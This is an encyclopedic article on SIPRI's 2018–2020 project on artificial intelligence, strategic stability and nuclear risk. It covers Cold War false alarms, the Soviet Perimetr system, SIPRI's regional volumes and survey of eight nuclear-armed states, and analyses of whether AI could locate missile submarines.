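# SIPRI's project on artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk

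## Automation in nuclear forces and the origins of the project, 1960s to 2018

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent institute, founded in 1966, that studies conflict, armaments and arms control from open sources. Between 2018 and 2020 it ran a project on how artificial intelligence could affect nuclear deterrence and nuclear risk, by which SIPRI means the likelihood that somebody uses nuclear weapons. Vincent Boulanin, a political scientist who works on emerging military technology, led it with Lora Saalman, then head of SIPRI's China programme. The project published three volumes of essays by regional experts, on the Euro-Atlantic area (May 2019), East Asia (October 2019) and South Asia (April 2020), and a synthesis by SIPRI researchers in June 2020. The researchers relied on public documents and specialists' views rather than experiments, so the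 results are informed judgement about systems that states mostly keep secret.

### Deterrence and short warning

Nuclear deterrence, as the United States and the Soviet Union practised it in the Cold War, depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, neither gains by striking first, because the victim can still do damage the attacker would find unacceptable. Both governments protected that ability by spreading their warheads over bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, and by putting some missiles in hardened silos and keeping others on the move.

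Strategic stability is the situation in which nuclear deterrence works. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) divides it into crisis stability, in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first, and arms race stability, in which none has an incentive to build up its nuclear forces. Both depend on confidence. A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack has a reason to build more of them and, in a crisis, to fire them while it still can, even if its doubt is mistaken. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) had defined strategic stability entirely in terms of belief, as states' confidence that their adversaries could not undermine their nuclear deterrent.

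Nuclear weapons that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore built early-warning systems (the satellites, radars and software that detect an incoming missile attack) and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, through which leaders decide on and transmit nuclear orders. Leaders had between a few minutes and a few hours to recognise a threat and choose a response. Both countries also adopted launch on warning, a posture that allows a state to retaliate after it detects an attack but before the warheads land. This keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it also means that a government may start a nuclear war based on sensor data alone.

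From the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union turned to automation, largely because their leaders would have only a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Machines that detected the threat and passed on the radar data faster would give them longer to decide. The extra time would help only if the information was right, and the sensors and computer chips of the period were poor. The two governments also automated parts of the planning for transmitting launch orders, refuelling bombers in flight, and targeting and guiding missiles.

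### Three false alarms

Boulanin and colleagues rely on three historical cases. In one, on 9 November 1979, computers at three American nuclear command posts showed a massive Soviet strike under way. Senior officers convened a threat-assessment conference, the intercontinental missile force received a preliminary warning, and the whole North American interceptor force went on alert. The officers then checked the raw data from the satellites and radars, found no sign of an attack and cancelled the alert. A software simulation of a Soviet strike had somehow appeared on the live warning display.

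On 3 June 1980 the American system again reported a Soviet launch, but the number of missiles on the display kept changing. Missile and bomber crews still went on alert while officers conferred. The raw data again showed no launch, and investigators traced the fault to a single failed computer chip.

At about half past midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was supervising the system, cross-checked the intelligence with his team, but they could not establish whether the alarm was real. Petrov reported it as false anyway, because he knew the system's technical limits and the attack made no sense to him: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." The alarm was false, and had been triggered when a satellite misidentified what it detected.

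In 1979 and 1980 the officers had a second source that settled the matter. Petrov had only his general knowledge of how a war would begin, which is why SIPRI later built one of its risk scenarios around a modern Petrov. The faults arose in different places (exercise software, a chip and satellite detection), so no single repair would have prevented all three. The cases are good evidence that warning systems fail, but much weaker evidence that people can be relied on to notice, because three cases give no error rate and the human check worked in all of them.

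### Perimetr

Partly because of such faults, policymakers in both countries refused to let machines make the higher-order assessments or the launch decision. Boulanin and colleagues find only two situations in which anyone considered automating command and control. One was active missile defence, where operators might have no time to respond and the system could be authorized in advance to fire. The other was a decapitating attack, which kills political and military leaders before they can order retaliation.

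The Soviet Union deployed a system for the second situation in 1985. Russian sources call it Perimetr; Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. It worked through a short if–then rule:

1. Is the system switched on? If not, nothing happens.
2. Has a nuclear weapon hit Soviet soil? If not, nothing happens.
3. Is there still a communications link to the war room of the Soviet General Staff? If there is, the system treats the leaders who could order an attack as alive, leaves the decision with them and does nothing.
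4. If the link is dead, the system treats those leaders as dead too, and passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker deep underground.

The system determined who had the authority to decide on a launch, but a person in the bunker still had to make the decision. Rockets could then broadcast pre-recorded launch orders to the missile force if the usual communications were down.

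Perimetr was reportedly meant to reduce the pressure to launch early as well as to ensure retaliation. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even after a decapitating strike has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The United States built its own signal rockets but no equivalent of the full system, for fear that a malfunction could lead to catastrophe.

SIPRI's publications differ slightly on how automated Perimetr was. Boulanin, summarising an essay by the SIPRI researcher Petr Topychkanov, wrote in 2019 of "fully automated" Soviet command-and-control systems that Russia decided to reactivate in 2011. The 2020 synthesis, which Topychkanov co-wrote, describes a semi-automated system and adds that outsiders cannot determine whether Russia's reported upgrades involve AI. The later wording fits the rule of human control better, but that control was thin. An officer in a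 sealed bunker, holding launch authority because a machine has inferred that everyone higher in command is dead, has very little to check that inference against, whereas Petrov had a team and some other intelligence.

### The 2017 study of autonomy in weapons

Nuclear command systems changed slowly after the Cold War. In 2016, the US armed forces were still using eight-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear operations, and the Department of Defense said it kept the system because it still worked. Automation spread much further in conventional weapons, and SIPRI's research began with automation in those weapons.

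Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, wrote for diplomats at the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. They define autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input once somebody has activated it, and they found experts classifying it in three ways:

- **By the human's role.** A semi-autonomous system needs human input at some stage of the task. A human-supervised one runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a fully autonomous one, nobody is in a position to intervene.
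- **By the sophistication of the machine's decisions.** Reactive systems follow if–then rules; a landmine detonates if the weight on it falls within a set range. Deliberative systems hold a model of the world and a goal, and compare possible actions before choosing one.
- **By function.** This approach looks at which tasks run without a human, such as navigation or target selection.

The study adopted the functional approach, which considers autonomy function by function, because a weapon may steer itself and still need a person to fire it. Perimetr, for example, automated the transfer of authority using a rule about as simple as a landmine's, but still needed a human at the end. These details are much more useful than knowing whether Perimetr counts as "autonomous".

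As of April 2017, the study's data set contained 381 military systems, mainly from the largest arms-producing countries. Of these, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were of unclear status. Movement was the function most often automated. Some 154 systems used autonomy for at least part of targeting.

| Use of autonomy in targeting | Systems |
|---|---|
| Aids a human, who keeps the decision to fire | 50 |
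| Can engage targets without direct human involvement | 49 |
| Aids a human; unclear whether it can also engage by itself | 31 |
| Unarmed or of unknown status, used to find targets for others | 24 |

Most of the 49 systems defend ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. They operate under human supervision and fire by themselves only when a person would be too slow. This is similar to the Cold War argument about warning time, except that the time available is seconds rather than minutes. At least 89 countries had such defensive systems or were developing them. The only offensive type in the group was the loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it finds a type of target that humans chose in advance.

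These weapons depend on automatic target recognition, a technology from the 1970s. The software compares a sensor reading with a library of stored signatures. Boulanin and Verbruggen found the criteria crude. Tanks were identified by shape and height, missiles by speed or radio emissions, and submarines by sound. Sentry guns could recognise a human being but could not tell a soldier from a civilian. Deployed systems could not learn new signatures, and false detections rose sharply in bad weather or against a cluttered background. These findings describe the technology of 2017. Boulanin and Verbruggen acknowledge that their data set is not comprehensive, that it comes from sources such as company websites and the press, and that many entries were hard to verify.

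The study left almost all questions about nuclear weapons unanswered. It was meant to inform the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which does not deal with nuclear arms or strategic stability. Its data set excluded guided munitions, including cruise missiles and torpedoes, mainly because collecting data on them would have required a separate study. The data set covered weapons and military robots, so it also left out early-warning networks and chains of command, where the Cold War problems had occurred. Boulanin gives the limits of the Geneva talks as a reason for the nuclear project, and could point to only a few earlier studies of the subject.

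### What machine learning changed

All the Cold War systems ran on rules that people had written. Programmers of such software must define the problem and specify how the machine should solve it, so they need to understand the task and its surroundings in advance. Machine learning removes much of that work. Engineers build a program that adjusts itself to data, for instance by comparing its answers on many examples with the correct ones, until it has learned statistical relationships that nobody wrote down. The idea is as old as AI research, but it took off in the 2010s with more computing power and digital data, and better methods for training layered neural networks. It did especially well at recognising patterns in images, speech and signals. This made it attractive for nuclear forces, because early warning is largely a matter of recognising patterns in signals.

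SIPRI was most concerned that engineers can observe such a system's inputs and outputs but have great difficulty following the computation in between. They therefore struggle to predict how it will react to inputs unlike those it trained on. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite two experiments on image recognition. In one, researchers altered a picture of a lion too slightly for people to notice, and the software labelled it a library. In the other, researchers generated images that meant nothing to people, and the software identified them as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence.

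Anyone with Perimetr's rule on paper can list every situation in which the system would pass on launch authority, but no one can do this for a large trained neural network. Existing methods of testing and verification could not certify such a network for military use. Engineers of safety-critical systems, including nuclear ones, were already wary of much milder unpredictability. They seldom use algorithms that make random choices, because the same input can then produce different behaviour. Training data is also a problem. In the 2019 volume, Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency pointed out that many key military problems generate little data and are hard to simulate. A large nuclear attack must be the extreme case, because no data from one exists.

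It is debatable how new this makes the danger. Several contributors to the 2019 volume thought that AI aggravates familiar nuclear risks more than it creates new ones, and Petrov could not see why his rule-based system was raising the alarm either. But after the alarms of 1979 and 1980, investigators could find and fix the causes, a misplaced simulation and a dead chip, whereas a trained network may have no such faulty part to find.

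### How SIPRI set up the project

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded the project. In December 2016 it invited proposals on technologies that could threaten nuclear stability, according to Philanthropy New York's *Carnegie Corporation Seeking Research on Emerging Technology Threats to Nuclear Stability* (2016). SIPRI won one of eight grants, which together came to more than $3 million, according to the foundation's *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security*. The foundation's list of its awards to the institute, *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)*, shows a 30-month grant dated 7 September 2017. The stated reason for the grant was that there had been little analysis of how machine learning and autonomy would affect strategic stability as they entered nuclear operations.

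The project's formal name was "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability", and some announcements add "and nuclear risk". SIPRI first planned to cover all nine nuclear-armed states. The final report covers eight, leaving out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. It asks four questions:

1. What is the state of AI, and what capabilities could nuclear-armed states derive from it?
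2. Why and how far are those states investing in AI, and do they have concrete plans for using it in their nuclear forces?
3. What could military adoption of AI do to strategic stability and nuclear risk?
4. How could states reduce or prevent the risks?

The working hypothesis was that the answers would differ by region, because arsenals differ in size and sophistication, some states adopt technology faster than others, and some rivalries are more lopsided or less mature. SIPRI therefore held regional workshops in Stockholm in May 2018, in Beijing that September and in Colombo, Sri Lanka, in February 2019. SIPRI reports that the Stockholm workshop had over 35 participants from 14 countries, including every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. A fourth workshop, in New York in May 2019, brought the regions together. According to SIPRI (2019), more than 25 specialists there worked through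 scenarios and discussed confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reduce mistrust of one another.

Holding a separate meeting in each region, with largely different experts, was a sensible way to collect views that a mostly Western literature had missed. But it is a weak way to test the regional hypothesis, because any difference in concerns between the South Asian and European essays could be due to either the region or the choice of experts.

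## The regional volumes and the survey of eight nuclear-armed states, 2019 to 2020

Many contributors to SIPRI's three regional volumes start from the fear that an adversary with better sensors and faster machines might destroy a country's nuclear weapons before that country could retaliate. They disagree about which states have the most reason to fear this and what a frightened government would do.

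### Boulanin's four areas

The first volume, on the Euro-Atlantic area, has 14 contributors. In one chapter, Boulanin divides nuclear forces into four areas and considers what machine learning and autonomy could change in each.

He sees major promise in early warning and in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). A drone could process its own images and pick out unusual troop movements. Other software could look for correlations across very different kinds of intelligence data, and might help commanders predict when an adversary was about to deploy or use nuclear weapons. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, gives a more modest example. Early-warning radars have to tell missiles from aeroplanes and birds, and a better algorithm could reduce false alarms.

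In nuclear delivery, machine learning could steer missiles more precisely and make them harder to jam. Unmanned aircraft and submarines could also replace some crewed bombers, crewed submarines and ballistic missiles. A government can recall these vehicles, unlike missiles, and they can stay out far longer than a crew could (a solar-powered Airbus drone flew for 26 days in 2018). Boulanin points out that these advantages come mostly from the vehicles' physical properties, since ballistic missiles already fly themselves to their targets. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres, has to be autonomous mainly because remote control works poorly deep under water.

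Boulanin also includes non-nuclear operations that could have strategic effects. Air defences could use machine learning to distinguish a commercial airliner from a bomber, and engineers could generate synthetic training data where real data is scarce. Machine learning could also help both sides in cyberwarfare and jamming, and could produce a convincing fake audio or video order that tricks a crew into launching a weapon or ignoring an attack. Robots could guard missile sites.

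He expected the least change in command and control, because these systems were already heavily automated and machine learning was too unpredictable for a task in which a mistake could start a nuclear war. He allowed for smaller improvements, such as better protection against cyberattack and long-endurance drones that relay orders when satellites fail. Governments could automate more of the launch process with ordinary rule-based software, like that in Perimetr, but they seem to agree that they should not. The main barrier is therefore a political choice, which a bad enough scare might change but better AI would not.

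John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research is less reassuring. He compares a nuclear command system to a dumb-bell. One weight is the detection of an attack, the other is the response once somebody has decided on it, and both are highly automated. The bar between them is human assessment and decision. Borrie worries that software will spread along the bar until the weights touch, at which point a fault in detection could lead directly to a response. His view is compatible with Boulanin's, but it shows that the usual promise to keep a human in charge of the launch does not cover the software that supplies the human's picture of events.

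Boulanin concluded that AI would not revolutionise nuclear strategy soon because the technology was immature, it could not yet credibly threaten a second-strike capability, and states could defeat it with countermeasures such as jamming a drone's communications or feeding false data to an adversary's algorithms. The first two reasons reflect the technology of 2019 and weaken as it improves. The third should last longer, because AI also improves hiding and deception.

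### Which states would automate?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the clearest prediction in the first volume, which is that the less a state trusts its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to automate early warning, put nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles or adopt launch postures that risk accidental use. His evidence is mainly what officials have said and what states have built. In 2016 the head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions. In 2012 a Russian commander said Russia could field an unmanned nuclear bomber by the 2040s, and Russia later leaked its discussions of Poseidon.

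This fits the prediction but is a weak test of it. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so its insecurity must lie in what its leaders believe. Outsiders infer those beliefs partly from the weapons the theory is supposed to explain.

Horowitz thinks the greatest danger may come from conventional war. If machines let one side win very quickly, the other side may fear losing before it can react. It might then give officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons, adopt launch on warning or, in the worst case, strike first. He notes that the cause is speed, and that hypersonic missiles could have the same effect without any autonomy.

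Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, explains how unmanned combat aircraft could shift the conventional balance towards the attacker. Britain had about 145 Typhoon combat aircraft, but only around 55 were generally available for the front line, partly because so many were needed to train pilots. Unmanned aircraft have no pilots to train, so they could spend most of their flying hours on operations. Factories could also replace lost aircraft faster than air forces can train aircrew. The shift would most alarm states that rely on ground-based air defences to protect critical sites, and Bronk names China, Russia, North Korea and Pakistan among them. These states might come to believe that they must use their nuclear weapons or lose them.

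Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich adds that conventional weapons increasingly threaten nuclear forces and their command systems, a problem known as entanglement. Governments have also become more willing to answer such attacks with nuclear weapons. The United States signalled in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a significant non-nuclear strategic attack, and Russia already held a similar position.

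Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argues that a government that overestimates its rival's AI may take destabilising steps even if the technology does not work. He therefore wants nuclear powers to communicate clearly about their AI capabilities. But states have reasons to exaggerate their strengths and hide their weaknesses, and their rivals know this.

Petr Topychkanov's chapter on Russia complicates Horowitz's prediction. Russia suspended Perimetr in 1995 and had it operating again by 2011. But the Soviet Union had about 39,000 warheads when the system entered service in 1985, and Russia had roughly 6,850 in 2018, 1,420 of them operationally deployed. Topychkanov argues that too few would survive an American first strike for the mass retaliation that Perimetr was built to trigger. Russia might then turn to limited pre-emptive strikes. Those require carefully calibrated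 plans, which would make automated retaliation less important and autonomous strike weapons such as Poseidon more so.

An insecure state might therefore automate its weapons but leave launch decisions to humans. Topychkanov's standard for retaliation is the weak point, because far fewer warheads than a "mass" response could still do unacceptable damage.

In all these accounts AI mostly frightens the weaker side, but Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae, researchers at Cambridge and Helsinki, describe a threat to the stronger side as well. A nuclear deterrent has to let authorised people detect an attack and launch a response every time, and must never let anyone else launch. Adding software to the systems that do this gives hackers more places to attack. Avin and Amadae are especially concerned about peripheral systems, such as communications satellites and planners' simulators, which get less security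 scrutiny than the launch system.

In one scenario, country A uses machine learning to search procurement and budget records for signs of which hardware and software country B has installed. It obtains copies of those products and searches them automatically for exploitable flaws. It then takes over a third party's insecure computers and attacks from them, disguising its traffic to match the normal pattern on B's network. In a second scenario, A profiles B's legislators, officers and potential recruits and sends each of them tailored messages to weaken support for B's nuclear force. These methods already exist, but machine learning could make them much cheaper. Offensive cyber capabilities also cost far less than a nuclear arsenal, so more states could threaten a nuclear power in this way.

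### East Asia and the fear of missing an attack

The second volume brings together 13 experts from East Asia, Russia and the United States. In her introduction, Saalman reports a widespread view in the region that AI could be an equaliser for weaker states. Many of the same experts fear that it will make the strongest states more aggressive.

Li Xiang explains why China might be vulnerable. China keeps many of its missiles on mobile launchers, and an attacker who cannot be sure of finding them all has to expect retaliation. AI could help the United States learn from reconnaissance data how China deploys the launchers, which routes they take and where they would fire from. That would reduce the uncertainty that protects them, even if neither country's missile numbers changed.

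Saalman describes the resulting Chinese worry as fear of a "false negative", meaning a real attack that the warning system misses. The famous Cold War incidents were all false positives, or false alarms. If operators set any detector to miss fewer attacks, it will raise more false alarms, but a government that mainly fears a disarming strike has a reason to accept them. Saalman argues that doubts about early warning could lead China to consider machine learning and automation for uses ranging from launch on warning to guiding hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre towards their targets at more than five times the speed of sound.

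Such a shift would put pressure on China's no-first-use policy, its pledge not to use nuclear weapons unless attacked with them. Launch on warning is formally compatible with the pledge, but after a false alarm the supposed retaliation would be a first strike. Chinese experts worry about American plans for fast, precise non-nuclear strikes that could destroy nuclear forces or their command systems. The pledge would bar China from answering such an attack with its surviving nuclear weapons. China could protect the pledge by hiding its missiles better or building more of them, but building more would worsen arms race stability.

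Weapons with ambiguous payloads make all of this harder to manage. Russia has said that its planned hypersonic vehicles will carry nuclear warheads. China has been less clear about the payload of its DF-ZF glider, so an adversary that detected one in flight would have to guess whether it was carrying a nuclear warhead.

Cai Cuihong argues that the traditional idea of strategic stability, as a balance between two nuclear powers, is too narrow for these problems. She would include conventional forces and technical, behavioural and institutional factors, and she treats the "psychological anxiety" that AI causes as a separate route to escalation. Her broader concept is more realistic, but including more factors makes it harder to judge whether a given weapon strengthens or weakens stability. Li's account of cyberspace, in which one dominant AI power creates instability but two rivals of similar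 strength can deter each other, is easier to apply.

The evidence on North Korea is thin. Hwang Ji-Hwan and Su Fei found a program that plays the board game go, a speech-recognition system called Ryongnamsan 5.1, and research on neural networks for robots and cyber operations. These projects indicate technical competence but do not show that North Korea uses AI in its nuclear forces. Saalman infers from them that the country may be preparing to use deepfakes and data poisoning (corrupting the data that an adversary's software learns from). Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons but rely on American ones for protection, and Arie Koichi fears that AI could undermine that guarantee. He wants both countries included in consultations about the technology.

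The volume is better evidence of what specialists in the region think than of what their governments have decided. The argument about false negatives relies heavily on Saalman, who edited the volume and wrote several of its chapters, though Li's chapter supports it. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, reports that China's strategic community still worries about the entanglement of new technologies across domains. A November 2025 Chinese white paper was the first to devote a chapter to the governance of space, cyberspace and AI.

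### South Asia

Topychkanov edited the South Asian volume. According to its executive summary, eight experts examined why machine learning and autonomy might become the focus of an arms race. Like many other developing countries, India and Pakistan were exploring AI for economic and social change.

India has a no-first-use policy, while Pakistan reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first, largely because India has stronger conventional forces. Kulshrestha (2020), in *Indian perspective on massive damage potential of advanced military technologies*, observes that campaigns against nuclear weapons have not stopped the search for conventional weapons that might do as much damage as an early atomic bomb, without the radiation. Such weapons could let India use great force without breaking its no-first-use pledge, but they would also give Pakistan more reason to threaten nuclear use early.

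Unmanned systems could worsen the same imbalance. Malinda Meegoda of Sri Lanka's Lakshman Kadirgamar Institute wrote a chapter of the volume on autonomous weapons in the region, their risks and possible countermeasures. In the Euro-Atlantic volume, Bronk had mentioned the India-Pakistan border as a place where pilots' judgement contributes to stability. He asked whether shooting down an unmanned aircraft would be less escalatory, because nobody dies, but also more likely to happen. The net effect could be more escalation or less. He also noted that India was struggling to develop stealthy, highly automated combat aircraft, so Pakistan had some time before it would face them.

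Disinformation is a further danger between India and Pakistan. Sauer had warned that deepfakes could cause leaders to misread a crisis. Missiles could cross between the two countries in minutes, which leaves officials little time to check whether a video is real.

Sethi (2026), an Indian scholar of nuclear policy, identifies four ways AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, including growing doubt about whether second-strike forces would survive. She argues that anything that lets one side do harm without fear of retaliation can destabilise a crisis. India can be stronger than Pakistan but weaker than China, and whatever it builds to reassure itself about China may alarm Pakistan.

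The regions thus differ more in how states can respond than in what they fear. Russia has a large arsenal and could plan limited pre-emptive strikes. China could move towards launch on warning, though this would somewhat weaken its pledge. Pakistan could threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Horowitz's link between insecurity and risky postures fits all three cases, but his narrower prediction about automation fits China best.

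### The survey of eight states

For the 2020 synthesis, SIPRI surveyed every nuclear-armed state except Israel. That meant the United States, Russia, Britain and France, along with four Asian countries: China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. For each country, the researchers examined the government's vision for military AI, its capacity to adopt the technology, and how far its armed forces had adopted it. They sorted military uses of AI into Boulanin's four areas.

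SIPRI preferred to call competition in AI a "capability race" rather than an arms race. AI is a general technology, more like electricity than a missile, and civilian companies were doing most of the leading work. States were competing more for skilled people, data and computing power than for large numbers of AI weapons. The researchers also worried that talk of an arms race could help cause one by encouraging governments to treat AI primarily as a security matter.

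The United States is the most useful test of what a survey like this can find, because it is among the most open about its military AI. Its Department of Defense presented AI as a game-changing technology in 2014. It later set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate its work, and in 2018 its research agency DARPA announced a five-year, $2 billion investment plan. Boulanin's Euro-Atlantic volume names these American systems and programmes in the four areas:

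| Area | System or programme | Purpose | Status around 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning and ISR | Project Maven | Analyse drone video | Conventional, for counterinsurgency |
| Early warning and ISR | Automated Image Understanding | Infer threats and intentions from images | Navy research project |
| Early warning and ISR | Sea Hunter | Track submarines from an unmanned ship | Prototype |
| Early warning and ISR | Littoral Battlespace Sensing gliders | Gather data under water | Conventional |
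| Command and control | Strategic Automated Command and Control System | Help transmit nuclear launch orders | Nuclear, in service since 1963 |
| Delivery | B-21 Raider | Bomb targets, with or without a crew | Nuclear-capable, in development |
| Delivery | X-45 and X-47B | Fly combat missions without a pilot | Prototypes |
| Non-nuclear operations | Perdix | Fly small drones as a swarm | Test programme |
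| Non-nuclear operations | DARPA spectrum challenge | Analyse unfamiliar radio signals during use | Research competition |

In the first area, Maven came closest to routine military use, but its task was to find insurgents. The Navy's image project and Sea Hunter were still experimental, and their relevance to nuclear forces depended on how the armed forces might later use them. The gliders were cheap enough to deploy in large numbers, but they too were conventional.

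The command system in the second area is nuclear, but it is the old network that ran on floppy disks and did not use machine learning. In the third, the B-21 could carry nuclear weapons and could fly without a crew, but the Air Force did not plan to fly it uncrewed on nuclear missions. The X-45, a prototype, had shown as early as 2005 that a group of unmanned aircraft could work together to find and attack air-defence sites. Both entries in the last area were for testing or research.

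Seven of the nine rows therefore concern conventional systems or research projects, and the other two contain no documented use of machine learning in a nuclear mission. The other countries look similar. Britain's Taranis and France's nEUROn were prototype combat aircraft that could carry out nuclear strikes only in theory, and China had several prototypes of the same kind. Russia came closer with Poseidon, which was still in testing, and with the robots that SIPRI found guarding its mobile Yars nuclear missiles against saboteurs, though these robots have no part in launching the missiles.

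These findings cannot rule out machine learning in nuclear forces. States keep the details secret, and SIPRI warns that they may exaggerate or play down the advances they do announce. AI also takes so many forms that a country can be advanced in one task and backward in another, so any overall ranking is doubtful. Borrie thought it would be surprising if nobody was already applying machine learning to early warning or target identification. A researcher can find a prototype ship in press reports and photographs, but new software in an existing radar may leave no public trace. Rival governments also have spies and satellites, but they face much the same difficulty in judging each other's software, so Rickli feared that they would guess wrong.

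## The 2020 synthesis on deterrence, early warning and escalation

In the fourth chapter of its June 2020 synthesis, SIPRI considers what might happen if nuclear-armed states adopted the technologies in its survey. The researchers drew on published work and the four workshops, where participants often disagreed about how plausible the scenarios were.

### Reassuring one state and alarming another

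SIPRI lists five ways AI could make a state more confident that it can retaliate, and therefore less inclined to build more weapons or fire early. Three build on uses that Boulanin had described: better early warning, better protection of nuclear systems (including software that predicts when parts are about to fail), and delivery vehicles that are harder to stop. Wargames could also help leaders prepare for a crisis, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had already built an online game called SIGNAL to study how players behave when they have low-yield, precise nuclear weapons. Finally, image recognition could help inspectors spot treaty violations in satellite photographs. The software would need good training data, though, and an accused government would have little reason to trust a program whose results nobody can explain.

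Most of these uses look threatening to rival states. Software that helps a state protect its missiles may also help it find a rival's, a problem strategists call the security dilemma. SIPRI identifies four applications that could destabilise deterrence in this way: remote sensing (mainly the search for submarines), conventional strikes on nuclear forces, missile defence and autonomous nuclear delivery.

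Sauer had described the entanglement problem, in which conventional strikes threaten nuclear weapons and their command systems. AI could make it worse by helping missiles, stealthy drones and hackers reach these targets. A weaker state that cannot match these capabilities might build more nuclear weapons to compensate.

Missile defence can weaken a country's ability to retaliate because the few missiles that survive a first strike are easier to intercept than a full salvo. SIPRI concentrates on the less familiar danger that an attacker may put low-yield nuclear weapons on drones or gliders if AI makes defences so good that a conventional attack no longer works. These drones and gliders can get through the defences but are harder to control. SIPRI sees similar reasoning behind the American deployment of low-yield warheads on submarines, though it also describes the deployment as a response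 to Russia's alleged plans to use nuclear weapons early in a war.

Experts expected Western states to refuse autonomous delivery of nuclear weapons because it would weaken direct human control over the weapons. They found Russia harder to predict, since its leaders endorse human control while developing the Poseidon drone. They did not think North Korea's capabilities would change deterrence relations, but they worried that a malfunction or a hacker could cause an accident with its weapons.

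### Can AI find missile submarines?

Submarines are the most survivable part of a nuclear arsenal, because an attacker that cannot find them cannot stop them from retaliating. Several scholars have argued that AI could change this by enabling cheap autonomous boats and underwater drones to search large parts of the ocean, follow the submarines they find and perhaps attack them. If that worked, states would lose their main reason for waiting out an ambiguous warning.

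SIPRI reports that naval experts were extremely sceptical of this scenario. Seawater muffles and distorts the signals that sensors detect, and it is hard to get a good sensor close enough to a submarine to be useful. SIPRI concluded that finding submarines in the open ocean would remain extremely difficult. It was more concerned about chokepoints, the narrow waters that submarines cross to reach their patrol areas, where drones could detect a passing submarine and raise an alarm. China, France, India and the United Kingdom have few missile submarines and use routes that an adversary could monitor. Trailing a submarine beyond a chokepoint would be harder, since navies have procedures for shaking off a pursuer.

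More recent work mostly supports this verdict and gives better reasons for it. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why better software cannot simply extract a submarine's faint signal from the noise. Submarine detection involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as early warning, and searching a large area requires thousands or millions of detection decisions every hour. Operators therefore have to reduce the sensitivity to limit false alarms, which lets quiet submarines go undetected. Neural networks can outperform older methods at particular tasks when they have enough training data, but they still do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise.

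Stefanick also estimates how long ten American attack submarines would take to find five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. He assumes that each attack submarine moves at 10 kilometres per hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres, without false alarms. He also assumes that the Americans know which fifth of the area each target is in, and that nobody tries to stop them. Two attack submarines could then sweep one target's area in 63 days, so the ten would find all five targets in that time if the targets stayed still.

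Moving submarines can slip into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding a given submarine within *t* days is roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/63), or about 95 per cent after 180 days. The chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180. If AI doubled the detection range, these times would halve, but a search lasting months would still be too slow for a surprise attack. The hunters would also have to keep track of every submarine until they were ready to strike.

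A government could instead try to follow the submarines continuously with drones. Stefanick considers a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres, in which drones take over from one another in trailing a submarine as their energy runs out. If they can communicate over 10 kilometres, they have to be spaced about that far apart, which requires around 100,000 of them. Many more would be in transit or under repair. Longer-lasting batteries would not solve this, because the number depends on how far the drones can communicate without being detected.

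Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reaches a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez finds that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improves detection, and only incrementally, and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. By contrast, a 2025 article published by City St George’s, a university in London, suggested that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. But such a forecast has to account for the problems of noise and communication, which faster progress in AI does not solve by itself.

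The evidence on chokepoints is more mixed. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that AI was unlikely to make the oceans transparent, but that China's underwater drones could be a growing challenge in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait. China is also developing a sensor network that would run from the seabed to satellites and use AI to combine the data. Horowitz is mainly concerned for American attack submarines. They are the greatest threat to China's missile submarines, so a network that kept American submarines away could make China's deterrent safer.

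More generally, Stefanick expects AI to help the defender more than the hunter, because new sensors, drones and mines are easier to install and maintain near home, and a state can collect far more training data in its own waters. This is reassuring for China and Russia, which keep their missile submarines close to their coasts, and for the United States, whose submarines have far more ocean to hide in. His study does not cover Britain, France or India. SIPRI's worry about small fleets still stands, because if a state has only one or two missile submarines at sea, an adversary that managed to trail them would have found the whole force.

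### Fear of weapons that do not exist yet

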